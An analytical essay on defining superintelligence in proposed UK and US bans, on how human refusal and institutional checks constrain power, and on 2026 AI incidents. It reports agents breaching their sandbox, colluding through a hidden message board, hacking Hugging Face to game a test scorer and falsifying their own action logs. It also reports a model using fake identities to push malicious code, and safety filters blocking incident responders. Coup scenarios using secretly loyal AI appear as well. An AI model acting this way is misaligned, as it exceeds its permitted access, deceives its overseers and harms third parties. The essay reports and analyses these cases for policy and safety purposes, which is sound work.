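One way to define superintelligence is by its effects. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British parliament in September 2026, applies the term to any AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not refer to how intelligent the system is. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this type rarely become law.

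A test of power avoids both of Aguirre's problems because it doesn't involve comparison with anyone's cognitive level, but nobody can safely run it. ControlAI therefore added a list of "precursor skills" that would suggest a system was getting close: breaking into computer networks, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can use it "independently". It still counts as independent if people merely supply resources or carry out what it directs, so an AI that hired people to do its physical work would qualify.

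An AI can have high ability without much power, and the reverse is also possible. If a developer built one system that scored exactly 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests and ran it at human speed on one computer, it would meet their definition of AGI. But it would be only as capable as a very accomplished adult, and no adult can overthrow a government alone.

Hendrycks and colleagues also list several kinds of dangerous AI that could arrive before AGI. One could design and carry out long cyber campaigns against power grids and defence networks. Another could engineer and produce a pathogen able to cause a pandemic, and a third could run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence. A system that combined the three might be able to disempower humanity even if it could not hear. It would not count as an AGI, because hearing is one of the ten abilities and a system without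 it could score no more than 90%.

The argument for a pause is about power, because premise 3 is that control fails. Ability matters as a proxy for power because people can measure it beforehand. Drink-driving laws work similarly. Impairment makes drunk drivers dangerous, but police can't easily measure it at the roadside, so legislators set a limit on blood alcohol, even though some people over the limit might drive safely. A proxy can be useful without being exact, but whoever chooses it has to know roughly how it relates to the danger. Alcohol limits are based on accident statistics, but nobody has comparable data on AI ability and the loss of control.

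### The definition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put both kinds of line into the bill they announced on 3 September 2026. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system counts as artificial superintelligence if it meets either of two tests:

- it "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", and does so across "a broad range of domains or tasks";
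- it has "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

Axios reported at the time that the full text was not yet public, so the final wording may differ.

The first test describes human-level AI, not superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because a system only has to match people to meet it. The sponsors have set a higher threshold elsewhere. Their press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence", and Sanders wrote on X about a mind "smarter than any human". A system exactly as able as an average adult would be illegal under the summary but legal under the other two descriptions.

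Models already on sale may well meet the bill's first test. Paying ChatGPT customers got access to GPT-6 Astra soon after the sponsors announced the bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman has a commercial interest in that claim, and ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop replied that the evidence was lacking. But the bill's first test is easier to pass than most definitions of AGI. It requires only "a broad range" of tasks, so a model that beats most people at mathematics, programming and drafting contracts could qualify even if its memory is poor.

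Whether a model meets the test would depend largely on who counts as "human". If the word means an average person, the test might cover models from 2024, since Aguirre gives OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 as examples of AI that performs at about the average human level. If it means an expert in each field, the case that the test covers Astra is weaker but still respectable. The phrase "can easily be modified" also widens the test. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a change of software and no further training, and a prosecutor could reasonably call that an easy modification.

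The sponsors probably didn't mean to outlaw products that many millions of people use. They would also pause advanced AI development until a regulator has written rules, which would have little point if a permanent ban already covered the same systems. A court might take this into account, but changing the wording would be simpler.

There is much less reason to think that Astra meets the second test. It is the first model that OpenAI has rated "critical" for cybersecurity, which means it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Such a model could do a government serious harm. Disempowering humanity would take much more, including a way to keep power once people noticed, and no published result shows that Astra could do it. Astra, the leading model when the bill was announced, therefore probably passes the bill's first test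 and fails its second.

Sanders and Casar could fix the first half of their definition by following Bostrom and banning only AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly everything. That wording would exclude current models. It might also exclude some systems that are no smarter than a person but much more powerful, which the second half of the definition would have to cover.

### A chess engine, a fast mind and a million copies

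Three cases show how far the definitions differ. The first is Stockfish, a chess program that no person can beat. The second is a single AI system exactly as able as a well-educated adult but a hundred times faster. The third is a million copies of a system slightly less able than that adult.

| Definition | Chess engine | Human-level system at 100 times the speed | A million slightly subhuman copies |
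|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Not superintelligent | Superintelligent in speed | Superintelligent as a group, if they cooperate well enough |
| Morris and colleagues | Superhuman, but narrow | At least Competent | Each copy could fall just short of Competent |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Close to 0% | 100% | Each copy just under 100% |
| The Act, first test | Fails | Passes | Arguable |
| The Act, second test | Fails | Unclear | Unclear, but the likeliest of the three to pass |

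Nobody proposes to ban the chess engine Stockfish, which is harmless because nothing outside the game depends on its moves. A system just as narrow would be dangerous if its one skill were breaking into power stations.

Definitions based on ability mostly ignore speed. Hendrycks and colleagues do test it, but their scoring stops at the human level, so a system a hundred times faster than a person gets the same 10% for speed as one that only matches a person. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year takes ten years to put 20,000 hours into a problem. The faster system would do the same amount of thinking in 200 hours, or just over eight days.

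A system that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person would gain less on projects that involve waiting, such as for a laboratory culture to grow or an official to reply. If a fraction w of the time a person would take is unavoidable waiting, the system would complete the project 1/(w + (1 − w)/100) times as fast. With a fifth of the time spent waiting, that is only 4.8 times as fast. The system would therefore have its greatest advantage in work done entirely on computers, such as hacking or AI research, and a much smaller one in building factories. Speed also doesn't supply insight, so a mediocre chess player with a hundred times as long to think may still lose to a grandmaster.

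A million copies have the opposite strengths. They can do a million things at once, but they can't speed up a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last. Aguirre points out that when one copy learns a skill, the others can acquire it by copying. What they could achieve depends largely on whether they can correct each other's mistakes. Suppose a person gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and a copy only 97%. Over a hundred steps, the person finishes without an error 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and the copy 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰). If a second copy checks every step and corrects nine errors in ten, the success rate per step rises to 99.7%, and the pair finishes without an error 74% of the time, twice as often as the person.

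That result assumes the checker doesn't miss the same flaws as the first copy. Copies of one model have the same parameters, so they probably miss many of the same flaws, and even a million copies would be no better than one at catching those. They may be very good at working together, though. According to the sponsors' press release, more than a thousand agents in OpenAI's July incident sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

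The number of copies depends on how many chips are available, which a test of a single model doesn't measure. The same model could be well below the threshold on one machine and above it in a data centre that can run a million copies. For this reason, Aguirre wants governments to cap the computation companies use to run AI systems as well as to train them.

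## How people's refusal limits power, and when it stops working

A data centre running a million copies of a model still needs people to supply its electricity, replace its broken parts and do any work its software can't. If enough of them refused, the copies would stop running. Premise 2 relies partly on this, but the campaigners who make the argument don't explain how refusal works or what it depends on. Political theorists have studied both questions, as they apply to kings and dictators, for nearly five centuries.

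### Why rulers need the people they rule

In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1552, Étienne de La Boétie, a French student who later became a judge, asked why whole nations put up with a tyrant who "has no other power than the power they give him". His answer was that a chain of people profit from the tyrant's rule. Five or six have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under the six, and the six hundred put six thousand in charge of provinces and finances, until millions have a small stake in his rule. He thought guards could not explain the tyrant's hold, since more Roman emperors had been killed by their own archers than had been saved by their guards.

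Two centuries later, the philosopher David Hume reached a similar view in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so a government has only "opinion" to support it, meaning people's belief that it serves them or has a right to rule. An emperor of Rome might drive his ordinary subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

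Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, built a theory of nonviolent resistance on the same idea. He writes in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* that rulers have to direct other people's behaviour, draw on labour and materials, punish disobedience and run a bureaucracy, and that they can do none of this alone. His *Social Power and Political Freedom* adds that a ruler grows weaker roughly in proportion to the help people withdraw, provided they can keep refusing despite punishment.

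A coup in Germany shows the theory at work. On 13 March 1920, several thousand soldiers marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as chancellor. The elected government had asked its generals to resist, but nearly all of them refused, which initially helped the coup. Then the government's Social Democrats and the trade unions called a general strike. Up to 12 million people stopped work, and Berlin lost its trams, gas and electricity. Senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank wouldn't pay out money on his signature. His troops could occupy the ministries but couldn't do the work of the people who had left them. He gave up on 17 March.

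The strike worked because Kapp had no other way to run the country. Rulers who don't depend on their citizens for money or soldiers are harder to stop. A strike by people whose work a ruler doesn't need puts little pressure on that ruler. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, cites the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals instead of taxes become less accountable to their citizens. AI could have the same effect by doing work that a government, a company or the AI systems themselves would otherwise need people to do.

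### What an AI system needs from people

People still make the chips that AI runs on, operate the power stations, repair the servers, hold the passwords and do most of the physical work in laboratories and factories. People in each of these roles can refuse. A grid operator can cut off a data centre, an administrator can withhold access to a network, and a laboratory can turn down an order for dangerous DNA.

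Whether anyone will refuse is less certain. Suppose an AI system tries to get a technician to connect an unauthorised rack of computers. The technician first has to notice that something is wrong, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice its agents' secret messages in July. Then the technician has to understand what the rack is for, although it looks like every other rack in the building. Refusing also won't matter if a colleague or a robot will do the job instead. Even then, the system might forge an email from a manager, offer a bribe or make a threat.

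People whose work is needed can limit power by refusing to do it only if they know enough about the work to object. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and most of them learned what they had been making only after the United States dropped the bomb. The project needed them, but they had no reason to refuse because each of them saw only a small part of it. An AI system could divide up a plan in the same way and hire people who never met.

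An AI system that needs human labour may do better to pay for it than to coerce people. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that using force invites retaliation. People might try to shut the system down, with help from whatever other AI systems they still controlled. Countries, similarly, often gain more from trading with their neighbours than from invading them. Paying for labour makes violence less likely, but it also makes refusal less likely, because people earning good money for harmless-looking work rarely ask who ultimately benefits.

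### Why the number of people matters

An abuse of power is less likely to succeed if it needs many people's cooperation. Suppose a plan needs n people, and each independently refuses with probability p. The chance that all of them comply is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, a plan that needs five people has a 77% chance of going ahead (0.95⁵), while one that needs 100 people has a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰). On these assumptions, even a very obedient society could block most large abuses.

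Automation removes this protection. If machines take over 95 of the 100 jobs, the plan's chance of success goes back up to 77%, even though the five remaining people are no more obedient than before.

The calculation also assumes that nobody else will do a refuser's job, but employers were using strike-breakers long before AI. Suppose two other people could take each of the 100 jobs, and they too would refuse 5% of the time. A job then goes undone only if all three refuse, which happens once in 8,000 cases (0.05³), and the plan succeeds 98.8% of the time.

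Real refusals aren't independent, either. People hear the same orders and justifications, and they watch one another. Hume observed that a tyrant's own strength reaches only a short way, so people's fear of him rests on "the presumed opinion of others". They obey because they expect everyone else to obey. According to Forethought, soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups partly because they expect other soldiers to stay loyal, and plotters often succeed by making their victory look inevitable. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, mentions bank runs, which work by the same mechanism. Customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail.

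Suppose instead that nine times in ten the plan looks lawful or unstoppable and nobody refuses, while one time in ten it looks plainly wrong and each person has a 50% chance of refusing. Each person still refuses 5% of the time on average, but the plan now succeeds about 90% of the time whether it needs five people or 100, so involving more people adds almost no protection.

Refusal can also spread. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's model of riots, one person in a crowd of 100 will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on, until all 100 are rioting. If the person who was waiting for one rioter waits for two instead, nobody joins the first, even though the crowd has barely changed. The same applies to strikes. When the unions called a strike in 1920, millions of Germans learned that others would stop work too, so few of them had to go first.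 Someone who wanted to prevent a strike could try to find the few people the rest depended on and buy them off. An AI system able to read everyone's messages would be well placed to do this.

AI workers might be more likely to all make the same decision than any group of people. A hundred identical copies of one model, given the same order, will probably nearly all comply or nearly all refuse. If each worker has a 5% chance of refusing, a plan that needs all 100 to comply will succeed 95% of the time with copies that always agree, but only 0.6% of the time with people who decide independently.

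### When a few people replace everyone who might refuse

Forethought applies this argument to coups. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. If AI could do all their jobs, one person or a small group could seize a country without persuading anyone else. Forethought thinks heads of state, military officers and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to try.

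One way to do this is to make AI systems openly loyal to a leader. In one of the report's invented scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace soldiers. Its engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. The robots therefore follow some illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. A chief executive whose company had replaced its researchers with obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Some of these systems might eventually run weapons that had passed every security test. A few people might also keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it to hack military robots or design and build weapons in secret.

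A plotter wouldn't need to automate the whole army. Between 1950 and 2010 there were more than 200 successful coups, and some plotters succeeded with a few battalions because they stopped other forces from intervening. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the military still relies partly on human soldiers. Officers hack an AI adviser that most of the military uses, and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support. The soldiers could still refuse, but each believes the others have already gone along.

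The new ruler could then replace La Boétie's chain of subordinates with AI, first the six thousand, then the six hundred and eventually the six. Strikes would lose their force because AI would do the strikers' jobs.

These scenarios require very capable AI. Forethought assumes systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers, and it described these capabilities as far beyond the AI of April 2025. But the systems don't have to be better than people at everything, and the robots only have to match human soldiers. The danger also doesn't depend on AI having aims of its own. Systems that did exactly what one person wanted could serve as that person's private army, so solving alignment in that narrow sense wouldn't remove the risk.

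Forethought itself raises several objections. AI systems won't be loyal to one leader by default, and there will be pressure to make them follow the law, especially in armies and governments. Military officers are cautious about handing weapons to machines. Methods for finding secret loyalties may improve as quickly as methods for hiding them. And if many people have access to similar AI, they can keep one another in check. Forethought replies that a war or another emergency could override this caution, and that access to the best AI may become very concentrated.

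Soldiers, officials and voters can also refuse the automation itself, because they can see robots arriving and for a while can still stop them. Forethought imagines a popular president who replaces civil servants with loyal AI despite media outcry and resignations, but this is fiction, so it shows only that the objection could fail. Whether people resist depends largely on how the change looks at the time. Automating the command of an army would alarm them, but automating a tax office would look like a sensible way to save money, even though it would also remove people who might have refused to investigate a president's enemies.

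Some of Forethought's remedies involve training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. This is in tension with human control, which includes the ability to overrule a system. A robot that refuses a general's order because it judges the order illegal is a safeguard only if its judgement is right; otherwise it is disobeying a lawful order. Forethought concedes that people may be reluctant to trust military AI with such judgements. Other remedies avoid the problem by keeping people necessary. Different officers could each command a small group of robots, large operations could require approval from several people, and only human soldiers could be allowed to act against a domestic uprising.

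### When institutions stop needing people

Refusal could also lose its force without anyone plotting to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that steady improvements in AI could erode people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. Companies would replace workers and then managers because AI was cheaper and better, and companies that held back would lose business to competitors. AI would produce more and more of what people read and watch. Governments would come to rely on AI for revenue, administration and security, and depend less on their citizens' taxes, work and goodwill.

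Each loss would make the others harder to resist. People without economic power have less influence on politics, and a culture made largely by AI might persuade them that handing over more decisions was sensible. The final stage would require AI that could compete with people in almost every role, but the erosion would start much earlier, in whichever jobs AI took first. People would face a long series of reasonable offers to save money, rather than an obviously outrageous order they could refuse. By the time they objected to the result, their refusal to cooperate might no longer disrupt anything.

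Tom Davidson, who worked on Forethought's report, disputes much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that human wages would disappear but points out that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners. If they earned wages, governments could tax more than half and give the money to people. He therefore expects a small part of humanity to hold economic power, rather than all of humanity to lose it.

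He also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies would lose power if alignment were solved. They could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He adds that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. He thinks refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

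One reply to Davidson is that ownership has value only as far as the state is willing to enforce it. In his scenario, nearly everyone is like a pensioner who, unlike a worker, can't earn back what they lose. People can also keep formal power after losing real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how the government spends them. But English kings resisted losing that power, and their opponents executed Charles I and drove James II from the throne. This suggests that people in power usually notice when they are losing it and fight back.

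Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects ordinary people to fight back as well. He criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Their feedback loops all make matters worse, he argues, whereas earlier technologies also provoked resistance that changed how people used them. He expects movements for and against AI, and thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict before anyone builds it.

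This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker reason to think that people would win. A protest movement today can call on workers whom companies need, taxpayers whom governments need, and soldiers who might refuse to disperse a crowd. In a fully automated economy, a movement of the same size would have less leverage. The number of strikers mattered so much in 1920 because they ran the trams and the power stations. If Jedlička is right about opposition, it would do the most good early on.

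Davidson's view isn't much comfort about refusal either. If a few people owned the machines that did all the work, everyone else would have as little leverage over the owners as over the machines.

### What people would lose

Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination means that someone or something has illegitimate power to make people do things they wouldn't otherwise do. A basketball coach also has power over the players, but with their consent and for their benefit. Incapacitation means losing the ability to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming relationships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole no longer influences how civilisation develops.

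These losses can occur separately. Bales writes about AI systems that seize power, but his categories also fit the other two cases. After an AI-enabled coup, the ruler would dominate everyone else and might or might not leave them able to live decently. Humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because one person would still be shaping events. Gradual disempowerment would threaten disenfranchisement first. People might live comfortably for a long time without anyone ordering them about, yet have no say in anything important. Bales also gives an extreme example in which humanity keeps the Earth and flourishes there while AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the galaxy.

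This kind of comfort would be precarious. Bales notes that disenfranchisement removes one protection against extinction, which is that people who care whether humanity survives currently make many decisions.

Bales also questions whether being needed keeps people safe. An AI system has a reason to dominate people only if it can overpower them and either benefits from their labour or could be harmed by their interference. He calls this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A weaker system couldn't take control, and a much stronger one might have no reason to. So if an AI system depends on people enough for their refusal to matter, it also has a motive to stop them refusing.

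A system beyond the zone would not need human labour, so it would have nothing to fear from a strike and one less reason to avoid harming people. It might take the land, energy and materials they live on without ever giving them an order. That would depend on the scope of its goals, and Bales regards the case for the most extreme outcomes as speculative.

### Is the threshold intelligence or replaceability?

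Premise 1 puts the threshold near the human level of ability. For refusal, a better threshold might be the point where AI no longer needs people. If a brilliant system runs in a single building with one power supply, operators who understand what it is doing can switch it off. But if one person controls a large force of robots that can guard power stations, run them and repair one another, nobody else can stop the robots by refusing to work, even if none of them is smarter than an average soldier.

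Intelligence still matters, because a clever enough system may not depend on people for long. The one in the building might persuade its operators to connect it to the internet, or design the robots that will replace them. It might also never need to replace anyone, if it could deceive the people it depended on as thoroughly as wartime secrecy kept the workers at Oak Ridge from knowing what their work was for. Refusal stops working once the system can either replace people or fool them so well that they don't think to refuse, and there is no reason to expect both to happen at the same level of ability.

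Replaceability has the practical advantage that inspectors can check for it. They could ask which operations in an army, a power grid, a chip factory or an AI company would stop if the staff walked out. Because AI already writes most of the software at the leading AI companies, people may become dispensable there well before they do in a chip factory. Governments can also keep people necessary after machines could do the work. The United States requires two officers to launch a nuclear missile from its silos, although engineers could have built a system that needed none. Such rules add expense and slow work down, so competing governments and companies will be tempted to drop them.

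A pause on training more capable models would not solve this problem by itself. It would delay systems that could deceive or outmanoeuvre the people they depend on, but generals, ministers and executives could keep replacing staff with the models they already have. The first half of premise 2 could therefore fail even during a pause.

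## How institutions check AI systems, and how the checks have performed

If AI can replace or fool the people who might refuse to cooperate with it, premise 2 depends on its other half, that institutions can detect and correct AI's failures. An institutional check is a standing arrangement for doing this, such as a court, a regulator, an auditor or a rival organisation. Unlike the strike against Kapp, which needed millions of people to stop work at once, a check needs only a few people, but they must do several things in the right order and quickly enough.

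### What a check has to do

Someone has to notice a failure, someone has to trace it to its source, and someone with enough power has to impose a correction. All this has to happen before the harm becomes irreversible. If noticing takes a time N, tracing takes T and correcting takes C, the check works only when

N + T + C < H,

where H is the time from the start of the failure to the point at which nobody can undo the harm. A powerful regulator can't correct a failure that nobody has noticed, and good monitoring is little use if nobody may switch the system off.

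Aviation has some of the best checks of any industry, but they can still be too slow. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Within about ten days, flight recorder data had pointed investigators to a faulty sensor and to software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have grounded the aircraft. Instead it told pilots how to react while Boeing worked on the software, although an internal FAA analysis that December estimated that the flaw, if left unfixed, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months.

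The correction came too late for the passengers in Ethiopia but in time for aviation as a whole, because a crash leaves the investigators, the regulator and the rest of the fleet intact. The argument for a pause depends on H being long enough for this kind of correction when AI is below the threshold. Premise 3 amounts to the claim that above the threshold H becomes too short, or the AI prevents people from noticing, tracing or correcting its failures.

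### Who checks AI in 2026

Most of the checking happens inside the companies. Developers test models before release, monitor them in use and can stop a training run at any time. They also investigate their own serious failures. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review of the July incident, with outside advisers, according to Fortune (2026). Company staff see more than anyone else and can act fastest, but any delay they recommend hurts their employer's business.

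Outside evaluators don't have that conflict, or at least not as directly. An evaluator who receives only a finished model can test how it behaves, but can't find out what happened during its training or whether anyone is watching the agents the company runs for its own use. Embedded evaluators can, because they work inside the company with much the same access as its staff. Amodei made embedding evaluators the first step of his September plan, and companies had already begun to try versions of it.

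Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the July incident, which they report on in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week investigation of Anthropic's own incidents. The two organizations can extend the investigation, and Anthropic has permitted its employees to share confidential information. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents, found after three weeks with access to the company's code, documents and engineers.

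Embedded evaluators can help notice and trace failures, but they can't order a company to do anything, and they are there only because the company let them in. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' account. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Government testers also depend on companies' consent. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported in September that Anthropic had released a new model without giving it to the institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

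A company that expects to be held liable for the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent it, even if no official ever inspects its work. But it isn't clear how existing law applies to an AI agent that nobody told to break in. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking law depends on whether someone broke in knowingly, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack anyone in particular. A civil claim for negligence would not normally require intent, but the victim would have to know whom to sue and think a lawsuit is worth the trouble.

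Courts and regulators are the only checks on this list that can compel a company to act. State attorneys general in the US can demand documents, and the Trump administration's restrictions on Mythos led Anthropic to disable two models. But no US agency certifies frontier models before anyone uses them, which the FAA does for aircraft. New bills would change that. These powers also apply to companies and people, and it is a separate question whether law could bind an AI system smarter than people, which can't be jailed and may not care about fines.

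### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It had meant to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

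| Date in 2026 | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | First signs | An agent in a training run tries to get past its limits and fails |
| About 26 May | First signs | Agents reach the internet; an OpenAI team observes forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board |
| 27 June | Missed warning | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
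| 5 July | Partial response | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Harm | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Disclosure by the victim | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and contained an attack by AI agents, source unknown |
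| 19 July | Detection by OpenAI | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Attribution | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | Disclosure by OpenAI | OpenAI announces its part in the attack |
| 23–25 July | Response | OpenAI locks down the models involved and stops training and running the main one |
| 26 August | Public account | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

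OpenAI took 11 days to detect what its agents were doing, counting from 8 July, or nearly eight weeks, counting from late May, when some of its staff first saw the message board. Sanders and Casar's figure of nearly two weeks is therefore generous to the company. Staff investigated alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the first time they traced the activity to the right test. But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand that the message board existed or why it mattered. Nobody who knew about it had the authority to stop the tests for good and was also inclined to do so.

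OpenAI also had a tool that might have caught the agents, but wasn't using it on these tests. Its models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and another model can read this text for signs of trouble. The company ran such monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

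Hugging Face did much better. Its own systems, which use AI to sort real threats from harmless noise, flagged the intrusion within days. To reconstruct the attack, its staff wanted AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The commercial models they tried first refused, because their safety filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. A check on misuse thus hindered the response to an attack in progress. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. It did in hours what Hugging Face says would usually have taken days.

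Hugging Face couldn't tell at first whose agents they were. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attackers had reached its data. The alert two days later was triggered by a separate attack, by agents on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating that attack, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The alert would not have gone off if the agents hadn't attacked OpenAI. Hugging Face would probably have identified the source eventually, since its investigation had turned up one of OpenAI's internal addresses, but it might have taken much longer.

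After the attack was traced to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues analysed more than a thousand records of the agents' actions and reasoning to find out why it had happened. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and tried to pass anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept their answers as honestly obtained. Press accounts had mostly described an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but the agents already had a way to produce answers.

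This investigation also found that at least a fifth of the agents studied showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained successful falsifications. The falsifications were small, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, never people. But people were relying on the same records to find out what had happened, so the falsifications threatened their ability to trace the agents' actions.

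OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. This excluded the missed warnings in May and June and OpenAI's response afterwards, so they examined the agents' behaviour but not the company's. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, can compel an airline to hand over evidence and decides for itself what to look at. METR wants something closer to this for AI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test or faked results, and it wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst ones.

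OpenAI's eventual correction was substantial. It locked away the models involved, paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and still had its largest planned training run on hold in late August. It now requires monitoring of the chain of thought whenever it trains or tests a capable model that can use tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

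OpenAI imposed nearly all of this on itself. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before anyone knew who was responsible. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences. He had no power to compel OpenAI to provide either. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding more information, and on August 24 Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop's article *OpenAI*. The subpoena came five weeks after OpenAI contained the incident, when the correction had already been made.

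### Was it in time?

The damage to Hugging Face was limited, and the check worked by the test in the inequality above. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed some private data. The company found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. It fixed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and kept operating.

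The agents' intrusion worked because OpenAI was slow to detect it. They went from running code on a single machine to administrative control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, while OpenAI took 11 days to detect them. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. An intruder trying to stay hidden could have used those credentials. The damage was small, but OpenAI's institutions had very little to do with that. The agents were trying to get a good score on a test, and activity on their message board had already dropped off by 13 July, partly because many of their runs had ended.

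### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The second incident occurred during a cybersecurity challenge run by one of the checkers, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The challenge involved seven models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Between 25 and 28 July, some of the agents began acting against real people and organisations outside the test. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

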